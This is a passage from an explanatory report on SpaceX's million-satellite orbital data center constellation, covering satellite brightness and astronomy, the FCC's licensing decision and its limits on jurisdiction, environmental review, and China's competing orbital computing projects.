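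Each data center satellite would have an area of 800 square meters, about 7.6 times that of a current Starlink's solar panels. If it were made of the same materials and held at the same angles, it would be about 2.2 magnitudes brighter at the same altitude. To meet the magnitude 7 target below 600 km, where SpaceX plans to start, it could reflect only about 13% as much light toward the ground per square meter as a Starlink that just met the target.

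A satellite's brightness also depends on which way its surfaces face. A BlueBird has to point a huge antenna at the Earth, while a data center satellite's panels only have to face the Sun. In *The growing number of satellites in orbit could soon make telescopes obsolete*, Hainaut, a critic of the constellation, said that SpaceX appeared to have designed its satellites to limit their effect on the sky, with reflective surfaces tilted away from the Earth and a narrow end pointing down. He expected them to be about as visible as Starlinks, which suggests that *Rings in the Sky* greatly overstates their likely brightness. But even if they were only as bright as Starlinks, most of them would still miss the target.

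Blue Origin has also said it will try to limit its satellites' brightness, but the AAS found no technical details or binding limits in the company's application. Blue Origin has not disclosed how large the satellites would be.

### What magnitude 7 protects

The target keeps satellites just too faint for the human eye to see in a very dark place, and it prevents the ghost trails in Rubin's images. Hainaut calls it a "welcome coincidence" that the two limits are the same.

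Higher satellites need to be fainter because they cross the sky more slowly and their light stays longer on each part of a camera's chip. The IAU's limit above 550 km is:

limit = 7 + 2.5 × log₁₀(altitude in km ÷ 550)

The International Astronomical Union (IAU) recommends that satellites be no brighter than about magnitude 7.6 at 1,000 km and 8.3 at 1,800 km, where Blue Origin's highest satellites would fly. A SpaceX satellite at 1,000 km that dimmed only to magnitude 7 would still be 80% brighter than recommended. The IAU also asks operators to stay below 600 km, which would rule out most of both constellations.

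Satellites at magnitude 7 would still leave ordinary trails in images. Even after allowing for its motion, the faintest satellite in Hainaut's simulation would look about 400,000 times as bright as the faintest object FORS2 can detect. Software can find a trail and remove the damaged pixels, but it can't recover the light of a star or asteroid behind it. Spectrographs, which split light into its colors, may not register a trail, in which case the satellite's light mixes unnoticed with the background. Satellites at magnitude 7 would add 0.6% to 1.5% to that background, while the best observatories try to keep all light pollution below 1%.

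SpaceX's target also covers only normal operation, and a satellite may be brighter while it climbs, descends or unfolds its panels. *Rings in the Sky* estimates that 7% of the satellites would be on their way up or down at any time if each trip took two months. That share would be considerably smaller if they climbed as quickly as SpaceX's Starlink satellites do. Dead satellites are harder to deal with because they can tumble, and a tumbling panel of several hundred square meters would flash unpredictably.

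The target is voluntary. When the FCC approved Starmind, it said that effects on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, SpacePolicyOnline reported.

### Heat and radio noise

The satellites would interfere with infrared and radio telescopes even while in the Earth's shadow. Based on simple geometry, about 5% of satellites at an altitude of 700 km, and 7% of those at 1,000 km, are above an average observer's horizon at any moment. With a million satellites, 50,000 to 70,000 would be above the horizon at once, day and night.

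The AAS is largely right that no design can hide a hot data center from an infrared telescope. A radiator at 60°C glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 8.7 micrometers, within a range that passes through the atmosphere and that astronomers use to study cool objects such as dust and forming planets. SpaceX could turn the radiators' edges toward the ground, which would reduce the glow for observers directly below but not for all observers.

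The AAS also says the satellites would make infrared observations "nearly impossible", but that claim is less certain. The radiators would emit very little at wavelengths shorter than about 3 micrometers, where much infrared astronomy takes place. Neither *Rings in the Sky* nor Jangid and colleagues modeled the satellites' heat. SpaceX points out that no widely accepted limit on such emission exists and has offered to develop one with the National Science Foundation, similar to the magnitude 7 target.

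SpaceX has a better answer on radio interference. Because its Ka-band transmitters are only a backup, their combined signal would not grow with the full size of the constellation. SpaceX also says it will filter the signals, no radio astronomy band is next to the bands it wants to use, and Starlink has caused no reported harmful incidents.

The AAS replied that transmitters also produce harmonics, weaker signals at multiples of the intended frequency. The fourth harmonic of 19 GHz, for example, is 76 GHz. In March, the AAS complained that SpaceX had not said how many satellites might transmit at once. SpaceX answered in May that normally none would, which addresses most of this concern if SpaceX keeps to it.

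That argument doesn't cover unintended emissions. Electronic equipment leaks radio noise whenever it is on, even when it isn't transmitting. A data center satellite is designed to run its processors around the clock, and the AAS notes that the noise can cover a wide range of frequencies. Shielding could contain much of it, but SpaceX has published no estimate of the noise from a full rack of processors in orbit. The AAS raised the same problem with Blue Origin's 51,600 proposed satellites.

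### Wildlife and the cultural value of the sky

Some people who wrote to the FCC feared that the satellites would disturb wildlife and human sleep. SpaceX replied that its brightness measures would address this. The size of the risk depends heavily on whether those measures work. If 100,000 satellites at magnitude 7 were visible at once, together they would give about 1/800 as much light as the full Moon. At magnitude 2, they would give about 1/8 as much, enough to matter to animals that are active only on dark nights. Some birds and insects also navigate by the stars, and nobody has tested how they would respond to thousands of moving lights.

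People have used the stars for navigation, calendars and religion for thousands of years. If the satellites were as bright as *Rings in the Sky* assumes, they would hide familiar constellations behind moving points of light and be visible even from cities where few stars are. Communities in the far north would get the least relief, because the rings would cross their sky throughout the long winter night. If the satellites were at magnitude 7, nearly all of this harm would disappear, but much of the damage to telescope images would remain.

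### Measuring the first satellite

Astronomers could replace most of these brightness assumptions with measurements by tracking the first AI1 in its working orbit. They would need to measure its magnitude from many places over at least a year, with its panels fully open and its computers running. They would also need to record how often it glints, because an average magnitude could hide the rare flashes that do the most damage to Rubin's images. Over the same period, an infrared telescope could measure its heat and a radio telescope could measure its electronic noise.

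Before launch, SpaceX could publish the computer models it uses to predict how each satellite surface reflects light. Measurements after launch would then show whether those models also work for satellites at 1,000 km.

If the satellites stayed fainter than magnitude 7 at nearly all angles, people on the ground would hardly notice the constellation, and the dispute would shift to how many trails astronomers can tolerate in their images. Satellites of magnitude 6 would be much worse for the Rubin Observatory. Hainaut estimates that with 20,000 such satellites, only 2% of SpaceX's total, the observatory would lose about 30% of its image area.

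## What the FCC decided and what it refused to consider

On November 25, 2026, the FCC's Space Bureau gave SpaceX nearly everything it had asked for. SpaceX may launch up to a million data center satellites and has 14 years to do it. The Bureau postponed one decision, on how SpaceX may dispose of old satellites from the higher orbits. It declined to weigh effects on the environment or astronomy, saying they lie outside the FCC's jurisdiction.

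### What SpaceX may launch

The license covers six groups of orbits between 500 and 1,002 km, according to SpacePolicyOnline and CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. SpaceX had asked in January for altitudes up to 2,000 km, but its March layout already stopped at 1,002 km, so it gave up little.

SpaceX may use the two Ka-band ranges it requested, but only as a backup for tracking and commanding its satellites. It must coordinate with other satellite operators in those bands, including future ones, and immediately stop any transmission that causes documented interference. These terms are close to what SpaceX had offered, but it now needs the FCC's permission to send routine data over those frequencies.

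The license lasts 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working. If that happened in 2028, the license would expire in 2043, only three years after the deadline for the full constellation.

SpaceX must also file a report by January 1 and July 1 each year. Newsweek says each report must give the number of satellites that communicated with Earth, the total deployed and the number removed from operation. Those figures will show how many of the million satellites SpaceX is building. They will be less useful for judging safety unless SpaceX also says how many satellites failed and how many it retired on purpose.

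### Deadlines that start easy

SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive its milestones altogether. It got a longer schedule instead:

| Share of the constellation | Usual rule when SpaceX applied | Starmind's deadline | Satellites required |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite | – | November 2033 (7 years) | 1 |
| 10% | – | November 2035 (9 years) | 100,000 |
| 50% | 6 years | November 2038 (12 years) | 500,000 |
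| 100% | 9 years | November 2040 (14 years) | 1,000,000 |

The intervals of 7, 9, 12 and 14 years match those of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio spectrum between countries. The FCC adopted them on July 22, 2026, when it rewrote its satellite licensing rules in *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026). The intervals apply to constellations licensed outside a processing round, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026). Companies that join a processing round must still meet the six- and nine-year deadlines.

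The same rules dropped the surety bond for constellations outside a processing round, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. So before the Bureau ruled on SpaceX's application, the full Commission had already written into its general rules much of what SpaceX wanted as an exception.

The FCC counts Starmind's deadlines from the date of the license. The ITU counts from when a government files for the frequencies, so its deadlines for the same constellation may come somewhat earlier.

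Most of the satellites are due near the end of the schedule. The requirement of one working satellite by 2033 is easy to meet for a company that hopes to begin production in late 2027. If SpaceX started launching in early 2028, it would need to average about 35 satellites a day to reach 100,000 in November 2035. It would then need 365 a day for three years and about 685 a day for the last two, not counting replacements for worn-out satellites. At three tons each, 685 satellites would fill about 20 Starships a day.

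Meeting even the 10% deadline would take 3,000 full Starship flights if each satellite weighs three tons. That averages about 380 flights a year from 2028, more than twice SpaceX's total launches in 2025. But the deadline is nine years away.

### What a missed deadline would cost

The FCC traditionally limits an operator that misses a deadline to the satellites it has already launched. Its July rules are more lenient for companies in a processing round. If an operator misses the six-year deadline but has at least one working satellite, it loses priority in its spectrum but keeps its full authorization. It loses the right to launch the remaining satellites only if it also misses the nine-year deadline.

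Starmind claims no priority, so the FCC can't take priority away as a penalty. The ITU's rules suggest a likely penalty. Since 2019, the ITU has cut a constellation that misses its 10% deadline to ten times the number of satellites it has in orbit, one that misses its 50% deadline to twice that number, and one that misses the final deadline to the number in orbit. If the FCC did the same, and SpaceX had 30,000 satellites in orbit in November 2035, SpaceX would keep permission for 300,000.

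SpaceX would therefore lose only satellites it had shown little sign of launching. It could also ask for more time, as Amazon successfully did in June. Amazon complained that other operators would have to plan around satellites that may never exist. The milestones do little to address this, because the first meaningful cut could not come before late 2035.

The license doesn't require SpaceX to build anything. If orbital computing proves unprofitable, SpaceX can stop after any number of satellites, and under the July rules it would have no bond to forfeit.

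### The disposal decision the FCC postponed

SpaceX asked to send retired satellites from above 600 km into higher orbits or into orbit around the Sun. Until the FCC rules on that request, the ordinary five-year rule applies, and SpaceX has to plan to bring those satellites down into the atmosphere.

The FCC treated Starlink more strictly in January. SatNews reported that the agency put off approving Starlink satellites above 600 km, so SpaceX could not launch them. For Starmind, the Bureau appears to have approved the higher orbits and postponed only its decision on disposal.

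The delay will not hold SpaceX back at first, because the company plans to start below 600 km. It has room there for up to 200,000 satellites, enough to meet the 2035 deadline. It would need higher orbits only to reach the 500,000 required by 2038.

SpaceX's engineers will need an answer before then. Raising a retired satellite takes far more fuel than lowering it, so the answer affects how much fuel the higher satellites must carry, and therefore how much they weigh.

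The postponed decision also puts the FCC in an awkward position. Granting the exception would put less metal into the atmosphere but leave more dead satellites in space, and SpaceX cited cleaner air as a reason to grant it. The FCC can hardly evaluate that reason while maintaining that the atmosphere is outside its responsibility.

### The Reflect Orbital precedent

The Bureau had already explained its view of its own powers on July 9, when it licensed a very different satellite in the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026). Reflect Orbital, a startup that wants to use mirrors in space to shine sunlight on the ground at night, had applied to test the idea with one satellite, Earendil-1, at about 625 km. More than 1,800 people wrote to the FCC about the application, and the AAS asked the agency to deny it.

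The Bureau reasoned that because the Communications Act forbids anyone to transmit by radio without a license, a license covers the radio station and what goes with it. The Act also tells the FCC to act in the public interest, but courts have held that this phrase doesn't let the agency regulate new subjects. In 2005, for example, a federal appeals court struck down an FCC rule about the design of digital television receivers because the agency's power over the broadcast did not extend to everything inside the set. The Bureau concluded that a mirror bolted to a satellite is outside its authority for the same reason.

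Orbital debris is the main exception. The FCC has reviewed debris plans since 2004 on the theory that debris can make satellite communication more expensive and less reliable. Starlight has no such connection to radio. The Bureau added that the FCC has no rules to protect optical astronomy and should impose any new kind of obligation through a general rulemaking, not in one company's license.

This is a respectable legal position, because an agency that could regulate anything attached to a radio would have power over much of the economy. But the reasoning has two weaknesses when the Bureau applies it to a million satellites.

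The first is that the FCC counts the benefits of a satellite's main function but leaves out the harms. The Bureau found it in the public interest to support Reflect Orbital's "potentially groundbreaking technology", meaning the mirror, but called the mirror's harms unrelated to its role in licensing radio. Starmind raises the same problem. FCC chairman Brendan Carr praised its computing infrastructure, which, like the mirror, is not radio. If the FCC counts the computers in SpaceX's favor, it is hard to see why it should ignore the light they reflect and the metal they leave behind.

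The second weakness concerns scale. In July, the Bureau argued as a backup that even if it had authority over the mirror, one satellite flying for two years was unlikely to do the harm that critics feared. It dismissed worries about a future constellation of mirrors as speculation and said it would judge any such application on its merits. Starmind is too large for that backup argument, so the Bureau has to rely far more on its claim that it lacks jurisdiction.

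The Bureau also relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies, to support its narrow reading of the Act. A judge who heard a challenge to Starmind would therefore owe no deference to the FCC's view that its authority is limited. The same approach could threaten the debris rules, which also depend on a broad reading of a radio statute. If astronomers won their argument for broad authority, those rules would be stronger, but a ruling for very narrow authority could weaken the only federal check on crowding in orbit.

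### Collision risk is a different kind of refusal

The FCC has authority over debris but has not used it to limit the combined risk from all the satellites in a constellation. The Bureau checks each satellite separately, and it wrote in the Reflect Orbital order that its rules "do not consider aggregate collision risks or casualty risks for satellite constellations." The FCC asked for comments in 2020 on a limit for large constellations but had not adopted one by July 2026.

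The FCC therefore would not need help from Congress to address the Secure World Foundation's objection that small risks add up. It would only need to finish the rulemaking it began six years earlier.

SpaceX's own promises may fill part of the gap. The Bureau required Reflect Orbital to keep the commitments it had made in its application, including its promise to work with astronomers. A similar condition in SpaceX's license would let the FCC enforce the company's promise to move a satellite when the chance of a collision reaches 1 in 100,000. The promise about brightness would be harder to enforce, because SpaceX said only that it was aiming for magnitude 7.

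### How satellites left environmental review

Until this fall, the FCC presumed that satellites have no significant environmental effect, but anyone could file a petition to show that a particular one did. If FCC staff agreed that it might, the applicant had to prepare an environmental assessment. On September 30, the commission voted to end this process by exempting satellites from NEPA entirely, according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026). The commission approved Starmind eight weeks later.

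Three weeks before the vote, the FCC published a draft, *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), which stated that the launch, deployment and operation of satellites are not "major federal actions", the only actions that NEPA covers. A senior FCC official told the online publication Pirate Wires that opponents wanted to "trap that entire economy under multi-year environmental review".

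Supporters of the exemption make three arguments. TechFreedom (2025), a think tank, told the FCC that NEPA has never applied to outer space, because Congress says so explicitly when it wants a law to apply there. SpaceX relied on the exclusion for federal actions whose effects fall entirely outside U.S. jurisdiction. In July, the Bureau cited *Seven County*, a 2025 case in which the Supreme Court held that an agency reviewing one project need not study the effects of a separate one. On that view, the FCC need not study rocket exhaust, because it is an effect of the launch, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses.

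The Center for Space Environmentalism (CSE), one of the critics, replied that federal law does not let the FCC separate a satellite's time in orbit from its launch and re-entry, since a satellite can't have one without the others.

The critics' argument is much stronger for re-entry than for launch. *Seven County* gives the FCC a good legal basis for leaving rockets to another agency. But the FCC itself reviews how each operator will dispose of its satellites, and its five-year rule requires operators to remove them from low orbit. When 200,000 satellites a year burn up over the Earth, they follow a plan the FCC approved. It is hard to call the resulting metal the effect of a separate project, and the metal doesn't stay outside U.S. jurisdiction.

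Earlier court rulings on Starlink didn't test whether a blanket exemption from NEPA is lawful. Viasat sued over an earlier change to Starlink and lost in 2022 because it could not show the direct injury needed for standing to sue. In 2024, DarkSky lost its challenge to Starlink's second generation. The FCC had assumed in that case, for the sake of argument, that NEPA applied to satellites, and then found no need for a fuller review, which is a narrower claim than a blanket exemption.

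The September changes also weaken the request by DarkSky International, Environment America and PEER for a single review of all the orbital data centers. In its draft, the FCC deleted the word "cumulatively" from its rules and argued that NEPA doesn't require it to add up the effects of separate projects. A coalition of state attorneys general had objected that these combined effects are foreseeable and result from the agency's own decisions.

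The FCC's own draft leaves one legal argument open, because the agency wrote that its duty to consult federal wildlife officials under the Endangered Species Act applies to all its actions, whether or not NEPA covers them. PEER's *Reply to Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to comments* (2026) had already raised "other applicable environmental law" alongside NEPA in March. A group that could show that brighter nights harm a protected bird or turtle might have a case under the Act. The Bureau would probably answer, as it did about the mirror, that the light has too little to do with the radio.

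### Who else could weigh the harms

No U.S. agency has clear responsibility for a constellation's total effect on the atmosphere or the sky.

| Possible harm | Agency with some authority | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Radio interference, including with radio telescopes | FCC | – |
| Collisions and debris | FCC | The combined risk of a whole constellation |
| Noise and pollution from launches | FAA | What the cargo does afterward |
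| Pollution from satellites burning up | None clearly | – |
| Light and heat that reach telescopes | None | – |

The FAA licenses launches and must review their environmental effects, though it has proposed waiving some of the requirements, Pirate Wires reported. It usually studies one launch site at a time, considering factors such as noise, wildlife, road closures and local air quality. In May 2025, for example, it approved up to 25 Starship launches a year from SpaceX's site in Texas. Maintaining a million three-ton satellites would take 6,000 launches a year. SpaceX will therefore need the FAA's approval repeatedly, which gives the FAA more practical power than any other agency to slow the constellation.

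That power only partly covers the harms in dispute. Each review covers one site and can easily find that the site's flights add little to the world's soot. The FAA also licenses re-entries, but only for vehicles designed to return intact, such as capsules and Starship, and not for satellites designed to burn up.

The FAA also reviews rocket payloads for safety and for consistency with U.S. international obligations, but its rules exclude whatever the FCC regulates. Now that the FCC has disclaimed responsibility for most of what a data center satellite does, an opponent could reasonably ask the FAA to review those functions. The FAA has shown no sign that it wants to do this, and a satellite's brightness isn't a safety hazard in the usual sense.

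NASA and the National Science Foundation know far more about these harms than either licensing agency, but they can only negotiate with SpaceX and send comments. In its main complaint about the order, the AAS said the FCC should consider optical and infrared astronomy because no other licensing agency can. That is a good argument for giving an agency the authority, but it doesn't prove that Congress has given it to the FCC.

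### Carr's public role

Carr showed his enthusiasm publicly while the case was open. *FCC Invites Elon Musk's SpaceX To Comment On Orbital Datacenter Plan* (Shaikh, 2026) reports that on February 4, the day the FCC invited public comments, he posted screenshots of the notice on X and repeated SpaceX's line about a Kardashev II civilization. In March he criticized Amazon five days after it filed its petition. On November 25 he announced the approval, writing that Starmind and its competitors would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence". Musk replied that it would be a "great asset to America and the world".

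Opponents can complain about these posts because a licensing case is supposed to resemble a court case more than a campaign, but the posts are probably not enough to overturn the license. The February post mostly repeated what the applicant had written, and the March post was about Amazon's own launches. The Bureau's staff, who issued the decision, had pressed SpaceX in the spring for information that its critics said was missing.

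Carr's posts would matter more in an appeal to the full Commission, where he would have a vote.

### Ways to challenge the license

The approval drew immediate criticism. Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026) emphasized the lack of an environmental review, and ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) reported skepticism among scientists. Pultarova's *Pollution and collision risks* (2026) reported that opponents in the United States and abroad were looking for ways to overturn the decision on December 7. No formal challenge appears to have been reported by then.

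The Bureau acted on authority delegated by the commissioners. An opponent has 30 days, until late December, to ask the Bureau to reconsider or the commissioners to review the decision. SpaceX can use its license in the meantime unless the FCC suspends it. A challenge looks unlikely to succeed, because all three commissioners approved the July licensing rules, according to the FCC (2026), and the agency had just removed the environmental ground for an appeal. DarkSky and three conservation groups had already asked the FCC to reverse its Reflect Orbital decision under NEPA and a second law, and Pirate Wires expected the new exemption to weaken their case.

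By law, anyone challenging a decision by FCC staff must ask the commissioners to review it before going to court. The commissioners have no fixed deadline for answering, so a lawsuit could be a long way off. The AAS would be a natural plaintiff. It took part in the case, and in the Reflect Orbital dispute it cited DarkSky's 2024 lawsuit to support its members' standing. Its best argument would probably be that the FCC misread the public interest standard by counting only the benefits of orbital computing. A court would give the FCC much more deference on NEPA after *Seven County*. Opponents could also challenge the September exemption directly, possibly with the state attorneys general who objected to parts of it.

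Congress could settle the question of authority by passing a law that tells the FCC or another agency to consider how satellites affect astronomy and the atmosphere. This would be the simplest solution, since the FCC's main defense is that Congress never gave that instruction. A new law could also apply to satellites that SpaceX has not yet launched, which will be nearly all of them for years.

**Other governments.** The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorize and continually supervise them. Countries must also act with "due regard" for each other's interests. A government that expects harmful interference with its own activities can ask for consultations. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer at Bond University, told Newsweek that the United States would remain responsible for SpaceX's activities under the treaty.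 He argued that countries shouldn't make decisions with global consequences through "domestic licensing alone".

The treaty has no court that can cancel an American license. China complained to the United Nations in December 2021 that Starlink satellites had come dangerously close to its space station, and a year later the FCC approved 7,500 more of them. A related agreement makes a country pay for damage its space objects cause, but if the damage happens in orbit, the victim has to prove fault. The agreement was also written with crashes in mind, which are very different from spoiled telescope images.

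The FCC's position creates a problem for the United States under the treaty. If the FCC's license covers only the radio and the debris plan, another government could fairly ask which American agency has authorized the rest of what a million satellites will do, and which one is supervising it.

### What it means for Blue Origin and the others

By November 25, the FCC had approved only one of the five American applications, SpaceX's. The decision came 294 days after the Bureau accepted the application. At the same pace, Starcloud would get an answer around the new year and Blue Origin in early February 2027.

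Both companies have good reason to be optimistic. The AAS's petition against Blue Origin is based largely on damage to astronomy, which the FCC now says it can't consider. NASA's questions about debris are more likely to lead to conditions, because they fall within the FCC's authority. Carr referred to "competitor constellations" in his announcement, which suggests that he expects more of them.

Blue Origin also needs fewer exceptions than when it applied. If in 2027 the FCC gave it the same schedule as SpaceX, it would need one satellite in orbit by 2034, 5,160 by 2036, 25,800 by 2039 and all 51,600 by 2041. To reach half, it would have to launch an average of about six satellites a day for 12 years, instead of 12 a day for six years. Blue Origin had also asked for an exception to the rule on incomplete applications. The Bureau dismissed the same request from Reflect Orbital as unnecessary,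 since staff can ask an applicant for more information.

Applicants also don't have to prove to the FCC that they can pay for their satellites, which helps a small startup like Orbital. The Bureau noted in July that the FCC dropped that requirement more than twenty years ago, and that a company's business prospects are not its concern.

The highest orbits Blue Origin requested, up to 1,800 km, are the most likely to cause problems. They are well above any in SpaceX's license, and a satellite that fails at 1,800 km will stay in orbit for many centuries. Approving them would be hard to reconcile with the FCC's caution about satellite disposal above 600 km. The FCC could approve the lower orbits first, as it did with Starlink, but Blue Origin would then share them with SpaceX, whose license came first and covers up to a million satellites.

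Companies that apply later will face a quicker process. The July rules generally cut the comment period to 15 days and set fixed criteria for when an application serves the public interest. They also require operators to share data on where their satellites are, which should help them avoid collisions. The FCC is also considering licenses that define a broad "operational envelope" within which a company could change its plans without asking again. SpaceX's May layout already gave the company similar freedom to decide later which shells to fill.

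## Does competition with China justify haste, and where does Europe stand?

China has launched more satellites built for AI computing than the United States has, but they are small and mostly process images and measurements taken in space. Its large orbital data centers, like SpaceX's, are still only planned. A slower FCC decision would probably have changed little, because SpaceX doesn't expect to deploy AI satellites before 2028. Europe has mostly studies and partnerships.

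### The argument for speed

When the FCC approved Starmind, chairman Brendan Carr said that "America is leading the world into the era of super intelligence", Newsweek reported. Musk had already told the investor Ron Baron in November that putting AI in space was the only way to compete with China, according to *Маск предложил перенести ИИ в космос для конкуренции с Китаем* (Миронов, 2026). The University of Virginia argues that the United States will need terawatts of power to keep its lead in AI, several times the country's present electricity use. A million AI1 satellites would supply only 0.12 terawatts.

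Antonio Gracias, an early SpaceX investor, told a defense summit in Pennsylvania in July that red tape was the only obstacle. "We just need to stay ahead. And we are ahead," he said (Luciew, 2026, *China's SpaceX moment?*).

Competition with China justifies a fast license only if computing in orbit affects who leads in AI, China is close to building it on a large scale, and the first country to do so would gain an advantage that later ones couldn't overcome. The wait for a license must also be what is delaying the American companies.

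Gracias himself gave a reason to doubt that China is close. He said China took 11 years to match SpaceX's first rocket landing, in 2015, and he expects copying Starship to take "a lot longer". SpaceX first caught a Starship upper stage in November 2026, so if he is right, China would not do the same until after 2037. A year of environmental review would leave most of that lead intact.

### What China has in orbit

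The best-known Chinese system is the Three-Body Computing Constellation, which the state-backed Zhejiang Lab leads and the startup ADA Space helped build. Its first 12 satellites launched on a Long March rocket on May 14, 2025. *把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* (戴, 2026) reports that each satellite can perform up to 744 trillion operations per second. Together, the 12 have about as much computing power as five Nvidia H100 chips.

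Two more satellites followed on July 24, 2026. One tests a GPU from the Chinese chipmaker MetaX, and the other runs weather models. The partners had 20 AI models running in orbit by then.

The satellites process data on board so that they can send less of it to the ground. 戴 reports that less than a tenth of the useful data that ordinary satellites collect reaches a ground station, because links are slow and stations are few. A satellite that can recognize cloud in its pictures can stop and try again later. Two of the satellites also look for gamma-ray bursts, and analyzing the signals on board has cut the data they send from hundreds of megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes.

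*三体计算星座* (蒋, 宁 and colleagues, 2026) describes two other tasks. On November 12, 2025, the constellation spotted a fire in northwestern China during routine photography and marked out the flames and smoke. On February 6, 2026, three satellites together mapped partly frozen bodies of water. ADA Space has also used the constellation's computers to control a robot on the ground, according to *China's lead in orbital data centres risks leaving Europe behind* (Lahiri, 2026).

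These are useful demonstrations of a different product from Starmind. In *China targets new space-based computing network to process data born in orbit*, Ling (2026) draws the same contrast between SpaceX, which wants to escape limits on Earth, and China, which hopes to process satellite data at the source. Zhejiang Lab's director, Wang Jian, has said there is no hurry to decide what the constellation is for. He compared it to the early days of electricity, when nobody could imagine washing machines or refrigerators (汪 and 盛汪, 2026, *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网*).

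The work also has military value. The University of Virginia describes Three-Body as part of China's military-space doctrine, and software that detects fires could be adapted to detect ships. These uses give the United States a good reason to put computers on its own observation satellites, but that doesn't require a million server racks.

China in Space's *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities* argues that American hype has ignored Chinese systems already at work. That is fair by number of satellites, but the American ones carry stronger chips. The single H100 on Starcloud's first satellite outperforms any one of the first 12 Three-Body satellites. Google launched its own chip on the first Project Suncatcher test satellite on October 1, 2026, earlier than planned, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克预言AI算力将全部搬上太空* (2026). On October 30 the satellite ran Google's Gemma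 4 model and sent a haiku to Earth as it passed over Svalbard.

### What China plans

Chinese companies and institutes have announced far more than they have launched:

| Project | Launched by July 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Three-Body (Zhejiang Lab and partners) | 14 satellites | 1,000 by about 2032 |
| Tiansuan (Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications) | 8 satellites | 300 |
| Xingshu (Fudan University and a Shanghai startup) | – | About 1,000 |
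| ALAYA (Nayuta Space) | – | 12,500 |

The first three rows come mainly from Ling and 戴, and the last from Lahiri. *Europe is significantly behind in orbital calculations* gives 2,800 planned satellites for ADA Space's network, so the Three-Body partners may be counting different things.

Even a complete Three-Body constellation would be small compared with Starmind. The Chinese plan is for 1,000 satellites that together perform a billion billion operations per second. Nvidia projects up to 3.6 times that for the single rack in one AI1. The two figures probably use different number formats, which inflates Nvidia's advantage, but one or two AI1s working at full speed might still match all 1,000 Chinese satellites.

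A project in Beijing is closer to SpaceX's plan. The Astro-future Institute of Space Technology, backed by the city government, wants to build a data center of more than one gigawatt at an altitude of 700 to 800 km. Its commercial arm, Orbital Chenguang, plans sixteen laser-linked spacecraft in sun-synchronous orbit, according to China in Space's *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed*. If the sixteen shared one gigawatt, each would need to supply more than 60 megawatts, equal to 520 AI1s.

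The first step is much smaller. Yicai's *Beijing Institute to Build China’s First Space Computing Center* reported that a test satellite, Chenguang-1, was due around the end of 2025 with roughly the computing power of one server on the ground.

Some of the published targets can't be right. Ehangzhou's *Chinese tech firms race to build AI computing capabilities in space* (2025) describes the Beijing project as both over a gigawatt and "megawatt-scale" in 2035, when it is supposed to surpass all of China's current ground-based data centers. Even a gigawatt is less than SpaceX's Colossus campus alone uses. Another startup, Zhongke Tiansuan, wants 10,000 GPUs in orbit by 2030 with a solar array of one square kilometer, according to Caixin Global (2026). An array that size could power at least fifteen times as many GPUs.

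The national plan is even vaguer. On January 29, 2026, a day before SpaceX filed with the FCC, Reuters' *China plans space‑based AI data centres, challenging Musk's SpaceX ambitions* relayed state media reports that China would launch AI data centers within five years. The plan, from the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), the main state-owned rocket and satellite maker, calls for "gigawatt-level" infrastructure. Lahiri notes that the policy documents don't appear to have been formally published.

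### Chinese money since the American filings

On the Chinese side, Orbital Chenguang has secured the biggest sum. TechRepublic's *China Startup Secures $8.4B in Credit Lines for Orbital Data Center Push* (2026) reports that the company secured credit lines of 57.7 billion yuan ($8.4 billion) in April 2026. The lenders are state-owned or state-linked banks, according to Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026).

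A credit line lets a company borrow money but doesn't mean it has spent any. The full amount also wouldn't cover the project's goal. At the prices van Berkel gives for data centers on the ground, the chips for one gigawatt cost $12 billion to $20 billion, not including building and launching the satellites. SpaceX's AI business spent $12.7 billion on capital investments in 2025.

Private investment is much smaller. Zhongke Tiansuan raised hundreds of millions of yuan in an early round, probably tens of millions of dollars. In June, Beijing's city government asked for project proposals and opened a space computing innovation center that brings together rivals such as GalaxySpace and LandSpace. *China unifies tech sector to build grid-free orbiting satellite AI data centers* (Morales, 2026) calls it a "forced" alliance. Pooling their work could save these companies money, though SpaceX's progress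 owes a lot to one owner's willingness to lose money on risky designs. Fortune (2026) doubts that the Chinese government would tolerate an entrepreneur as independent as Musk.

### 200,000 satellites in a queue

In late December 2025, China asked the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) to register two networks, CTC-1 and CTC-2. Each would have 96,714 satellites in 3,660 orbital planes, according to ISS Tracker's *China files ITU paperwork for megaconstellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites*. Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026) reported that by June 2026 China's filings covered 244,000 satellites, but it had only 1,300 to 1,900 in orbit.

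In such a filing, a government sends the ITU a description of a network and the frequencies it would use. The filing date sets the network's place in a queue, and later applicants must coordinate their radio signals with those ahead of them. A filing does not mean that any satellites have been built or authorized for launch. Filing costs little compared with building satellites, so the ITU worries about "paper satellites", which are filed for but never built.

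China has to start launching to keep its place. The ITU's deadlines, which the FCC copied for Starmind, require a working satellite in each network by the end of 2032, 10% of the planned satellites by the end of 2034 and all of them by the end of 2039. Ten percent is about 19,300 satellites, at least ten times as many as China now has.

The filings are also weak evidence of a race to build orbital data centers. IEEE ComSoc's *China ITU filing to put ~200K satellites in low earth orbit* describes them as preparation for a broadband network, which needs protected frequencies. Starmind claims no protection, so it gains little from ITU priority. Faster FCC approval wouldn't improve that priority anyway, because it depends on when a government files with the ITU, not on when its regulator grants a license.

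### Rockets, electricity and chips

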